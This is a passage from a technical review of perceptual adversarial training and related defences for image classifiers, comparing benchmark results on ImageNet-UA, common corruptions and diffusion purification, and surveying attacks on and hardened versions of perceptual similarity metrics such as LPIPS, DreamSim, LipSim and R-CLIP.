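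These numbers are less alarming than they look because the measure can become very large when two attacks are almost equally difficult. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 must come from a pair of attacks whose difficulty differs by less than 0.02 points. The constant also depends on which attacks a model has already seen, so the benchmark's team compares only models trained on the same attacks. In those comparisons, the variation penalty makes PAT somewhat more stable.

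### Elastic attacks, larger networks and more data

The two warping attacks, elastic and StAdv, are generally the hardest types for the 16 models. PAT has the best average ratio against StAdv, at 50.4, while a model trained on L∞ attacks with synthetic data has the best against elastic attacks, at 38.5. Strong protection against one kind of warp evidently doesn't guarantee a lead against another. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues judged their training settings partly by performance against StAdv, but not against elastic warps.

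The benchmark's team then trained new PAT models at an AlexNet bound of 0.5, with three runs per setting, to see what would improve them. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case one, because the models became more vulnerable to elastic attacks. Training on either an LPIPS or an elastic attack, whichever gave the higher loss, hardly changed the curves. After about 100 epochs, the ratio on LPIPS attacks also began to fall, a sign of overfitting to the training images.

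Larger networks did not help either. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher clean accuracy and higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The team suggests that larger networks overfit to the type of attack they train on. However, the larger networks tended to have better worst-case ratios on StAdv and ReColorAdv. Most published PAT results use ResNet-50, but a smaller network might have done as well with less computation.

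Adding a million synthetic images to the training set of a PAT ResNet-18 raised its clean accuracy and increased its average ratio to 69.14. This is higher than the leaderboard's best score, but the two are not directly comparable because this experiment used weaker Lp attacks. The worst-case ratio stayed about the same overall. It improved for pixel, JPEG and LPIPS attacks, stayed low for elastic ones, and dropped considerably for StAdv and ReColorAdv, the warps and color changes where PAT originally had its advantage.

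### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues built their collection of attacks to test models on changes unlike those in training. The 2019 version included JPEG and elastic attacks, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a texture made of small striped patches. A 2023 revision expanded the collection to 19 attacks outside the Lp framework and named the benchmark ImageNet-UA. Its score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under eight core attacks at medium strength.

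Four of the eight are the JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor attacks. The other four are new:

- *Wood* overlays wavy rings like the grain of a plank.
- *Glitch* grays the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the color channels within each bar.
- *Kaleidoscope* covers the image with colored polygons.
- *Pixel* averages the colors within square blocks, as if the resolution were lower.

Fog is now one of 11 extra attacks that developers may use to tune their defenses. The core attacks are not used for tuning, which guards against the problem with PAT's ablations.

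Each attack adjusts the settings of its effect to fool the classifier. The snow attack, for example, uses PGD to set the brightness of individual flakes. The attacks therefore reduce accuracy far more than ordinary bad weather does. In one comparison, accuracy was 74.1% after a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% after the gradient search.

The revision includes a test of PAT and PAT-VR with ResNet-50 classifiers on the usual 100 classes:

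| Training | UA2 | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| PAT-VR | 29.5% | 69.4% |
| PAT | 26.2% | 75.0% |
| L2 attacks, ε = 4,800/255 | 25.0% | 71.6% |
| L∞ attacks, ε = 8/255 | 17.5% | 79.7% |
| Standard | 3.2% | 88.7% |

PAT leads the best Lp-trained model by 1.2 points, based on the 25.0% listed for that model in the full results. The main text of the revision gives 22.6% instead, which would make the lead 3.6 points. PAT also has slightly better clean accuracy than the L2-trained model.

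The small lead is informative because Laidlaw and colleagues had no control with a larger L2 bound. The bound here is four times the one they used to test L2 attacks in their main ImageNet-100 results, and pixel training with it comes close to PAT. But the attacks also differ from those in the original paper, so the comparison can't show how much of PAT's earlier lead came from the L2 bound.

PAT-VR's advantage over L2 training is larger, at 4.5 points, with a loss of 2.2 points in clean accuracy. Repeating the attacks with different random starts changed UA2 by only about 0.1 points for two other models, so noise in the attacks is unlikely to explain any of these gaps. However, each method has only one result, and two training runs of the same method could differ by a point.

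Many of these attacks fall outside the perceptual threat model, because anyone would notice snowflakes or colored polygons. Kang and colleagues checked that people could still name the object. Their raters labeled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones. Glitch was the exception at 80.2%, and the raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. PAT's 26.2% therefore measures how far its robustness extends to visible changes, which the method was not meant to cover.

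Models can also score well on the benchmark without adversarial training. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best model is DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained without labels or adversarial examples. It scores 27.7% with 86.1% clean accuracy, while the best Lp-trained ResNet-50 scores 13.9%. However, DINOv2 may seem robust partly because the attacks are weak. Under L∞ attacks at 4/255, its accuracy was 15.3% with ordinary PGD and 0.0% with two of AutoAttack's components. The UA2 attacks also rely on ordinary PGD, so stronger versions might lower its score too.

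In the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, MNG reaches 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training. Combining L∞ training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with fractals and similar pictures, raises the score from 41.4% to 47.4%. MNG's result is consistent with its high average on *MultiRobustBench*, and both show that training on varied pixel attacks can protect against many other kinds of image changes.

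### Common corruptions

Laidlaw and colleagues found that PAT made classifiers slightly more resistant to ordinary noise, blur and bad weather than Lp training did. Kireev and colleagues tested the same 15 corruptions at five levels of severity and got a different result. Their table entries are average accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
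|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L∞ attacks | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| L2 attacks | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| PAT | 93.4% | 80.6% | 71.5% | 45.2% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| The same plus RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, PAT beats standard training by 6 points but trails L2 training by almost 3. On ImageNet-100, it does worse than standard training.

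Much of the disagreement comes from the metric. Laidlaw and colleagues' relative score leaves out a model's errors on unaltered images. On ImageNet-100, corruption lowers the standard model's accuracy by 39.1 points and the PAT model's by only 26.3. PAT gets the better relative score because its accuracy drops less, although the standard model still classifies more corrupted images correctly. Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score of 0, because its accuracy never falls.

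The size of the perturbation bound also matters. When Kireev and colleagues tuned adversarial training for accuracy on corrupted images, small bounds worked best. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training reached 82.7% with a bound of 1/255 but only 73.8% with the customary 8/255, slightly below standard training. The best L2 bound was 0.1, a tenth of the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' robustness tests. Laidlaw and colleagues had compared PAT with Lp models trained for adversarial robustness, which are weak baselines for accuracy on corrupted images.

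The ImageNet-100 comparison is also unfair to PAT because its bound was not tuned. Retraining PAT would have taken too much compute, so Kireev and colleagues used the released model, a ResNet-50 trained at its original bound. The other models are ResNet-18s with tuned bounds, and their clean accuracy is about 15 points higher. A PAT model trained at a much smaller bound would probably recover most of that gap in accuracy.

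The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing because Kireev and colleagues retrained PAT with the same ResNet-18 as the other methods and tried five bounds. They also removed random brightness and contrast changes from PAT's training because these overlap with the test corruptions. PAT still did worse than plain L2 training, so a learned distance is not automatically better than a pixel distance for robustness to corruptions. RLAT beats L2 training, but only by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet-100.

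AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, is 4.5 points ahead of RLAT on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 ahead on ImageNet-100 when it includes a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Adding RLAT raises AugMix's accuracy by one to two points. For someone concerned about problems like fog on a camera lens rather than attacks, RLAT is a useful supplement to augmentation, but there is little reason to use PAT.

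PAT does better on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Its calibration error on corrupted ImageNet-100 images is 8.0%, compared with 10.0% for standard training and 9.1% for RLAT. On CIFAR-10, its error is 12.0%, which is lower than the standard model's 16.6% but higher than RLAT's 9.9%.

### Cleaning the image instead of hardening the classifier

Diffusion purification defends a classifier by adding enough random noise to the input image to drown out a small adversarial change, then removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification. It needs no adversarial examples in training, so it isn't tailored to any one type of attack.

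*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) compares diffusion-based purification with PAT on CIFAR-10 under L∞, L2 and StAdv attacks. It reports significantly better clean and robust accuracy for purification on all three. The baseline figures come from the original papers, so the tests were not identical. The comparison also depends on the PAT model used, since the AlexNet-bounded one does much better against StAdv than the self-bounded one.

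A bigger concern is that the attacks used to test purification may have been too weak. An attacker has to compute gradients through many denoising steps, and the random noise changes each time the defense runs. An attack that handles either problem badly will make the defense look stronger than it is. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examines the earlier test methods and recommends a more reliable one.

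*DiffAttack* (2023), which is unrelated to the image-generating attack of the same name, attacks the purification process directly. It uses the standard L∞ bounds of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Some of its tests apply adversarial examples built against purification with one classifier to purification with another. Because attacks can be designed specifically for purification, the 2022 accuracies are best read as upper limits. PAT's accuracy under StAdv is also best read as an upper limit, but PAT is simpler to attack because its classifier is an ordinary network with ordinary gradients.

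In later work, diffusion models still do better against unseen attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *CausalDiff* (2024), adversarially trained models resist the type of attack they trained on but do poorly on others, while purification has much better average robustness. CausalDiff, which uses a diffusion model to separate the features that determine an image's label from the rest, does best on every attack in the comparison. It is also the most robust method on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy there is much lower than other methods'.

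Purification research has tested a narrower range of attacks than these results suggest. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that earlier work mainly studied changes to individual pixels, and tests purification against changes to an image's frequencies instead. No common ranking compares PAT with purification. *MultiRobustBench* accepts only classifiers that always give the same output for the same input and run no optimization while classifying, because its attacks could give misleading results for others. This excludes the standard form of diffusion purification.

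The two defenses also differ in when they need extra computation. PAT needs it only during training, so the finished classifier is as fast as any other ResNet-50. Purification runs a diffusion model on every image before classifying it, which may be acceptable for a few medical scans but too slow for live video.

### PAT as a baseline

Newer training methods have not solved the problem of multiple attacks either. In experiments with 12 attack types, when Dai and colleagues added a regularization penalty to training on StAdv, the classifier's average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%, but its union accuracy rose only from 1.0% to 5.2%.

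PAT now serves mainly as a baseline for such methods, and PAT-VR is probably the better starting point for anyone who still wants to train against LPIPS attacks. PAT-VR scores higher than plain PAT on *MultiRobustBench* and ImageNet-UA, and its main drawback is slower training. Either method is most suitable when the defender needs a single fast classifier and expects small warps or color shifts. Against mostly pixel-based attacks, Lp training with extra data gives better average robustness and classifies many more ordinary images correctly.

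## Attacks on the metrics and metrics built to resist them

PAT trains only on changes that are small under its metric, so errors in the metric affect training. If the metric overestimates the distance between an image and an altered copy that looks the same, the copy falls outside the bound and PAT doesn't train on it. If the metric underestimates the distance to a copy that looks different, the copy falls inside the bound, and the classifier learns to give it the original label even if it now shows something else.

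A metric that overestimates perceptual distance leaves a classifier open to invisible attacks. One that underestimates it wastes training on visible changes and, in the worst case, teaches wrong labels. Underestimates also distort testing, because LPA can count as successful when it has changed the object and the classifier has correctly changed its prediction.

### Attacks on LPIPS in both directions

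*E-LPIPS* describes one attack for each error. The attack that produces underestimates takes a photograph *a* and a very different photograph *b*, and searches for the image closest to *b* in L2 distance that stays within a small LPIPS distance of *a*. This limit is the LPIPS distance between *a* and a slightly noisy copy of it. Across 30 photographs, the resulting images were about 16 times as far from *a* in L2 distance as the noisy copy when LPIPS used VGG, and 15 times as far when it used SqueezeNet. In the published examples, the resulting images look nothing like the originals.

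To produce overestimates, they maximized the LPIPS distance while keeping the L2 change small. With VGG, the distance between the two nearly identical images reached 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the dataset. With SqueezeNet, it reached 1.74 times that average.

The researchers judged visibility by measuring L2 distances and looking at the images. A small L2 distance is adequate evidence for the overestimates, since a small enough pixel change is nearly always invisible. But a large L2 distance does not prove that two images look different, as the shifted stripes showed, so the evidence for underestimates depends on the example pictures.

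The researchers also measured how unevenly LPIPS responds to small changes. For a small pixel change v, the squared form of LPIPS is about ½vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. H matches the matrix JᵀJ in the PPGD step, apart from a factor of two and the channel weights. On 64×64 images, its largest eigenvalue was about 112 million times its smallest. Because the squared distance grows with the square of the change, the same LPIPS distance allows a change roughly 10,000 times as large in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one. PPGD favors the insensitive directions by design, so an attack on a classifier can produce changes that LPIPS underestimates, even if it wasn't designed to do so.

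These experiments used the fitted channel weights, which PAT leaves out. Many of those weights are zero, and a metric that ignores some channels probably misses more changes than one that uses them all. PAT's version may therefore underestimate changes less often, but it still underestimates some, since people noticed many of the LPA changes.

### Flipping a metric's choice

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, attacked a wider range of metrics. They used examples from BAPPS, a dataset in which people choose which of two distorted copies is closer to the original image, and kept only the 12,227 on which all the judges agreed. For each metric, they then altered the copy it rated as closer until it rated the other one as closer.

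Their PGD attack took up to 30 steps and could change each pixel by up to about 4 levels out of 255. FGSM, a one-step attack, could change each pixel by about 6 levels. A third attack changed a single pixel and used only the metric's output, without gradients. The table shows how often each attack flipped a choice where the metric had agreed with people. DISTS is a learned metric that compares structure and texture and tolerates small shifts.

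| Metric | Agreement before attack | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 on pixels | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

When PGD attacks only the examples that a metric originally gets right, AlexNet LPIPS falls from 92% agreement to 20%, while pixel-wise L2 keeps 61%. The advantage of LPIPS over pixel distance therefore reverses under attack. DISTS keeps 72%, so a learned metric need not be as fragile as LPIPS.

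These flips come from overestimates, because the altered copy looks the same but its measured distance from the reference is larger. Ghildyal and Liu also ran PGD in reverse, altering the less similar copy until LPIPS gave it the smaller distance. This produced underestimates and flipped 59.9% of the choices on which AlexNet LPIPS had agreed with people. Both attacks changed pixels by about 1.3 levels on average.

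A flip requires a much smaller error than the ones in *E-LPIPS*. Where AlexNet LPIPS agreed with people, its distances to the two copies differed by 0.169 on average, measured in the squared, weighted form. An attack only has to close that gap, which doesn't make unrelated pictures score as identical. The gap also explains why flip rates vary between datasets. On 256×256 images from a compression contest, PGD flipped all 3,820 of AlexNet LPIPS's correct choices and 87% of DISTS's. On another dataset at the same size, where Ghildyal and Liu kept only examples with a human preference above 85%, the rates were 73% for AlexNet LPIPS and 4% for DISTS.

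### Attacks that carry over between metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a defender uses, so Ghildyal and Liu tested whether attacks on one metric also work on others. They used StAdv to warp images until the AlexNet LPIPS ranking changed, kept the 2,726 examples in which they judged the warp invisible, and tested these on other metrics. They then added 20 steps of PGD against AlexNet LPIPS to the same images.

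| Metric | Flipped by the warp alone | Flipped by the warp plus PGD |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on pixels | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 26% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 6% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 33% |
| DISTS | 6% | 33% |
| PIM-1 | 31% | 39% |

PIM-1 is a learned metric designed to withstand small shifts, but these warps flip its output more often than that of any other metric in the table. Robustness to an ordinary shift, which moves every pixel equally, evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to an optimized warp.

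The transfer rates are a weaker result than the direct attacks. Ghildyal and Liu selected examples that had already flipped AlexNet LPIPS's choice, and these probably include many close choices that would be easy to flip in other metrics too. On the dataset with clearer human preferences, transferred PGD examples flipped fewer than 12% of each metric's choices. For PAT, this suggests that a second metric could catch some of the first one's errors, but not those caused by a weakness they share.

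### Attacks on DreamSim

DreamSim joins the features of three large image models and measures the angle between the resulting vectors. Its makers tuned it on NIGHTS, a dataset of synthetic pictures that differ in properties such as pose, viewpoint, color and number of objects. As in BAPPS, people choose which of two pictures is closer to a reference. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference picture with the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack. Altering the reference can change its distance to both pictures at once.

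DreamSim agreed with people on 96.16% of the unaltered examples. An L2 change of 0.5 lowered this to 46.27%, a change of 1 to 16.66%, and a change of 2 to 0.93%. Even the largest of these changes is almost certainly hard to see. On a 224×224 image, it averages about 1.3 levels per pixel value. Workers in Laidlaw and colleagues' human study rarely noticed its weakest L2 attack, which made a larger change.

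A score near zero means the attacker can almost always reverse the metric's choice, but it doesn't show whether one distance grew or the other shrank. Ghazanfari and colleagues showed an overestimate directly in a second experiment on 500 ImageNet pictures. They maximized the difference between the features of each original and an altered copy, using an L2 change of 1. The average DreamSim distance rose from 0 to 0.6, about what it would be between pictures of different things.

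*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* shows an equally extreme underestimate for CLIP, one of the models inside DreamSim. The researchers started from a gray image and adjusted it until its CLIP features matched those of a photograph. The resulting images looked like noise to people, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.99 over 100 photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. A newer, more accurate metric can therefore make both kinds of error as badly as LPIPS does.

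### Averaging over random transformations

E-LPIPS makes LPIPS harder to attack without training it on attacks. It applies the same random transformation to both images, measures the LPIPS distance between them, and averages that distance over many transformations. The transformations combine shifts of up to seven pixels, flips, reordered color channels, changes in brightness and reductions in size. An attacker has to find one change that misleads the metric under most of these transformations.

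Three changes to the network also help. E-LPIPS compares all the convolutional layers and the pixels, randomly switches off 1% of the activations, and replaces max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest activation in each small area, so an attacker can alter the others without affecting later layers.

The researchers repeated the underestimate attack as they added these parts, using gradients that accounted for the randomness. The table shows how far the attack got from the original in L2 distance, relative to the slightly noisy copy.

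| Version of the metric | Distance reached |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| All layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| Shifts, flips and rotations added | 10.8 |
| Color changes added | 6.3 |
| Several image sizes added | 4.6 |
| Random switching-off of activations added | 3.0 |

E-LPIPS also reduces overestimates, though less impressively. The attack that raised the VGG distance to 3.12 times the average between different photographs raised the E-LPIPS distance to 0.63 times that average, so two nearly identical pictures can still score more than half as far apart as two unrelated ones.

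Averaging over random transformations usually fails to protect classifiers. *E-LPIPS* argues that a metric is different because an attack on it has to control activations in every layer, while an attack on a classifier has to change only the final output. That is plausible for underestimates, where the attacker has to change the picture while keeping all the activations close to the original. It's less convincing for overestimates, since a large change in a few layers is enough to raise the total distance.

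On unaltered BAPPS examples, E-LPIPS agrees with people 69.16% of the time, which is between the scores of the two LPIPS versions it was compared with (68.65% and 70.07%). The closest measure of its agreement under attack comes from Ghildyal and Liu's transferred examples, where the results are mixed. Warped examples changed 21% of E-LPIPS's choices, compared with 6% for ordinary VGG LPIPS. But on their dataset with clearer preferences, PGD examples changed only 1.4% of its choices, compared with 11.4% for VGG LPIPS.

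One random evaluation takes about 10% longer than VGG-based LPIPS, or 20% longer with gradients, but a precise distance requires averaging at least 300 such evaluations. Training could probably use one transformation per attack step, since the noise averages out over many steps. Testing whether an image is within the bound would take much more computation.

### Retraining the LPIPS weights

R-LPIPS keeps the AlexNet features and retrains the channel weights adversarially. For each BAPPS example, Ghazanfari and colleagues alter one of the two distorted copies to make the metric disagree with human judgments, then adjust the weights to correct it. They train one version with an L∞ bound of 8/255 and another with an L2 bound of 1, and recommend the L∞ version.

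Averaged over the six BAPPS categories, R-LPIPS scores 69.2 on unaltered examples, compared with 69.8 for LPIPS. When an L∞ attack of 8/255 alters the first copy, LPIPS falls to 59.9 and R-LPIPS to 62.4, so adversarial training recovers only about a quarter of the lost agreement. Computing a distance takes no longer with the new weights.

R-LPIPS may be less robust than these gains suggest. In a later test, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models* used a stronger attack on the reference image, with half the L∞ bound, and cut R-LPIPS's accuracy on BAPPS to 7.0%. The two tests are not directly comparable, because they altered different images and one scored agreement with individual workers while the other scored the share of correct choices. Still, 7.0% indicates little robustness under either measure.

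Changing the weights can make the metric rely less on fragile channels, but it can't make those channels stable. PAT leaves out the fitted weights, so it would lose this correction entirely.

To show that LPIPS can overestimate perceptual differences, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered ImageNet-100 images to maximize the change in LPIPS features while keeping the L∞ distance within 0.05, a change they describe as nearly imperceptible. Nearly all the altered images scored above 0.5 under LPIPS but much lower under R-LPIPS. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is almost 13 levels out of 255, and workers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study often noticed L∞ attacks at only 8 levels. Some of the large LPIPS distances may therefore have been correct.

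Another problem with the comparison is that retraining can change the metric's scale. Dividing every distance by ten would make the distances smaller without changing which of two copies is closer to the original. A lower R-LPIPS value alone therefore does not show that the metric has become more accurate.

The same problem affects their attack on PAT. They reran PPGD and LPA on the CIFAR-10 models, first with a bound of 0.5 in LPIPS and then with 0.5 in R-LPIPS:

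| Model | PPGD, LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | PPGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 26.6% | 9.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that attacks based on R-LPIPS are stronger. But if R-LPIPS gives smaller values, the same bound of 0.5 permits larger changes, which would strengthen any attack. They say the altered images in their examples look unchanged. If people confirmed this, the experiment would show that PAT misses invisible changes because LPIPS overestimates them. If not, R-LPIPS may be underestimating visible ones.

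### Certifying how fast the distance can change

The LipSim metric gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on the failure of known attacks. Its network f is *1-Lipschitz*, which means that its output can't move further than its input:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

Ghazanfari and colleagues build the network from layers that each satisfy this rule, so the whole network does too. They scale its output to length 1 and use the cosine distance d(x, z) = 1 − f(x)·f(z). If an attacker changes x by δ, the distance to any other image z changes by

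$$\big|(f(x+\delta)-f(x))\cdot f(z)\big|\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2 ,$$

because f(z) has length 1. A pixel change with an L2 size of 0.1 can therefore change the distance by at most 0.1.

The same argument gives a guarantee for a choice between two pictures. Suppose the reference is at a distance of 0.10 from picture A and 0.30 from picture B, so LipSim prefers A by a margin of 0.20. If an attacker changes the reference by δ, the margin can change by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the L2 distance between f(A) and f(B). If that distance is 0.8, no change with an L2 norm below 0.20/0.8 = 0.25 can reverse the choice. Bounding the two distances separately would only rule out changes smaller than 0.10, because it doesn't account for the fact that changing the reference affects both distances together.

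The formula also limits the guaranteed radius to at most 1, because the margin equals f(x)·(f(A) − f(B)), which can't exceed the distance between f(A) and f(B) when f(x) has length 1. Changing every value of a 224×224 color image by one level out of 255 has an L2 size of about 1.5, which is larger than any radius this method can certify.

On NIGHTS, the version trained for the most robustness agrees with people on 82.9% of unaltered examples. Its answer is both correct and guaranteed not to change on 66.4% of examples within a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and on 23.5% within 108/255 (about 0.42). Actual attacks do less damage than the guaranteed worst case. In Ghazanfari and colleagues' own test, a version with 85.6% agreement on unaltered examples agreed with people on 72.2% after an L2 change of 2, compared with 0.93% for DreamSim.

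LipSim's main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, where it is more than 10 points behind DreamSim. Its certificates take little computation because they need only the measured distances. Earlier methods based on random noise have to sample many noisy copies of each image.

A Lipschitz limit keeps a small pixel change from producing a large distance, which guards against overestimates but not, by itself, against underestimates. For example, a network that gives every picture the same output is 1-Lipschitz, yet it puts a cat and a truck at distance zero. LipSim avoids this through training, first to match DreamSim's features on ImageNet and then to match people's choices on NIGHTS, but neither step guarantees that it won't underestimate distances.

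### Metrics from adversarially trained encoders

R-CLIP changes the features themselves by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder for two passes through ImageNet on L∞ attacks of up to 4/255. One method trains the encoder to keep the features of each attacked image close to the original encoder's features for the unaltered image. Another uses the ImageNet labels. As with ordinary CLIP, the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors.

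They also ran the same test on earlier metrics. The attacks alter the reference image, with an L∞ bound of 4/255 or an L2 bound of 3. R-CLIP is not trained on L2 attacks. The entries show how often each metric's choices match people's, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, L∞ | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, L∞ | BAPPS, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
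| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP, trained without labels | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| The same, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

The attacked BAPPS scores for R-LPIPS and LipSim are identical, which could be a copying error, but R-CLIP's lead on NIGHTS is too large for such an error to matter. When the researchers increased the attack from 100 steps to 1,000, R-CLIP's L∞ score stayed at 74.3% and its L2 score fell by only half a point. They found no further failures after adding 5,000 queries of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

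Training CLIP on attacks also improves its agreement with people on unaltered pictures, by 3 points on NIGHTS and 6 on BAPPS, but lowers its accuracy at ordinary classification. The researchers suggest that this training suppresses features that carry little meaning for people. Laidlaw and colleagues' first draft, by contrast, found that it made a ResNet-50's distances less useful for predicting which attacks people noticed. The results may differ because the networks differ, or because choosing the more similar of two visibly altered pictures is a different task from noticing a faint change.

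The BAPPS results matter more for PAT than those on NIGHTS because BAPPS compares distorted copies of one patch, which is closer to the small changes that PAT needs to measure. On BAPPS, the best version in the table gets only 30.2% of choices right under the L∞ attack. R-CLIP is robust when two pictures differ in pose or content, but an attacker can still make it rank the larger of two distortions as the smaller.

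A test of content filtering shows R-CLIP's resistance to underestimates more clearly. The researchers classified each picture by finding its nearest neighbor in a labeled collection. They then altered unsafe pictures by up to 8/255 to bring their features closer to those of safe ones. The detection rate fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP and from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with R-CLIP.

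Changing a gray image until its R-CLIP features match those of the original also produces a recognizable version of the original instead of noise. The result is sometimes shifted or flipped left to right, and R-CLIP still rates it as almost identical to the original. R-CLIP therefore underestimates the visible change, but this is a minor problem for PAT because mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change its label.

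Computing an R-CLIP distance takes no longer than with ordinary CLIP, but its encoder is far larger than the AlexNet that PAT normally uses.

### Newer quality metrics

Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) report in *BiRQA* that many image quality metrics that compare a distorted picture with its original are also still vulnerable to attack. Their attacker makes the metric underestimate the visible damage in the distorted picture.

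Ordinary adversarial training is awkward for this task because an attack may slightly reduce a picture's true quality, making its original score slightly wrong. BiRQA therefore uses unaltered pictures with reliable scores as anchors, and trains the metric to keep each attacked picture's score between those of the nearest anchors above and below it. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10, each picture has anchors within 0.25 points on either side, and the metric scores the anchors to within 0.1. If an attacked picture's score never falls outside the range between its anchors' predicted scores by more than 0.1, its error is at most 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.45 points. This bound applies to pictures that meet those conditions during training and does not certify the metric against new attacks.

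With this training, BiRQA's rank correlation with human scores under four unseen attacks rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84, where 1 means that the metric and people rank the images in the same order. Unlike LipSim and R-CLIP, BiRQA compares simple measurements of structure, local detail, color and texture instead of the features of a large image model. It can process about 15 high-definition frames per second, roughly three times as fast as comparable transformer-based metrics.

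Researchers who study attacks have begun to allow for these weaknesses. Dai and colleagues use several quality measures in their work on transfer attacks, partly because an optimizer can attack any single one. This makes one faulty metric less likely to give a misleading result, but PAT needs a single distance to bound its search. A combined distance, such as the largest of several, would exclude an image if any one metric exceeded the limit. It would underestimate changes less often, but any one metric's overestimate could make it too high.

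### Using a hardened metric to train classifiers

In 2023, Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed running PAT with R-LPIPS, a method they call R-PAT. There appears to be no published result for a classifier trained using PAT with R-LPIPS, E-LPIPS, LipSim or R-CLIP.

The closest experiment, in Laidlaw and colleagues' first draft, set PAT's bound with a ResNet-50 hardened against L2 attacks. The large gains in robustness are encouraging for R-PAT, but the hardened network probably also allowed larger changes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a more reliable metric.

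Self-bounded PAT also uses a partly hardened metric, the classifier itself, but that classifier still has almost no accuracy under LPA with AlexNet distances.

Correcting the metric's overestimates of perceptual distance would add invisible changes to the allowed set, which should make the classifier more robust but may lower its accuracy on clean images. Correcting its underestimates would remove visible changes from the set, which should make training easier. A fair test would therefore set each metric's bound by asking people how visible the attacked images are, rather than using one number for all metrics. It would then train identical classifiers and test them on the same held-out attacks.

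### The return of the pixel norm

Hardening a metric against Lp attacks is awkwardly circular. PAT uses a learned metric because Lp norms match human perception poorly, but R-LPIPS and R-CLIP use L∞ balls to define which images the metric should treat as similar, and LipSim uses L2.

LipSim's outputs have length 1, so its distance between an image and an altered copy is half the squared L2 distance between their outputs. The outputs are no farther apart than the images, so the LipSim distance is at most ½‖δ‖₂², where δ is the change to the image. A LipSim bound of 0.5 would therefore include every change with an L2 size of up to 1, the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues use to test CIFAR-10 models. PAT with that metric would contain ordinary L2 training as a special case.

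This would also weaken the evidence for generalization. If a metric was trained on L∞ attacks, a classifier trained within its bound has indirectly learned from them too. L∞ attacks would no longer be a fully held-out test, and L2 attacks might not be either. Stronger evidence would come from warps, color shifts and other changes that neither the metric nor the classifier was trained on.

Defenders of hardened metrics can reply that hardening uses the Lp norm for a much narrower purpose than defining similarity. Lp distance fails as a full definition because it excludes harmless warps and, at large bounds, allows visible damage. But a sufficiently small pixel change is invisible, and any good metric should rate it as small. Hardening imposes only that requirement, and human choices or pretrained features determine how the metric treats all other changes.

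This reply is sound if the norm bound is small enough. R-CLIP's training bound of 4/255 is much easier to justify than R-LPIPS's 8/255, which makes the metric insensitive to changes that people often notice.

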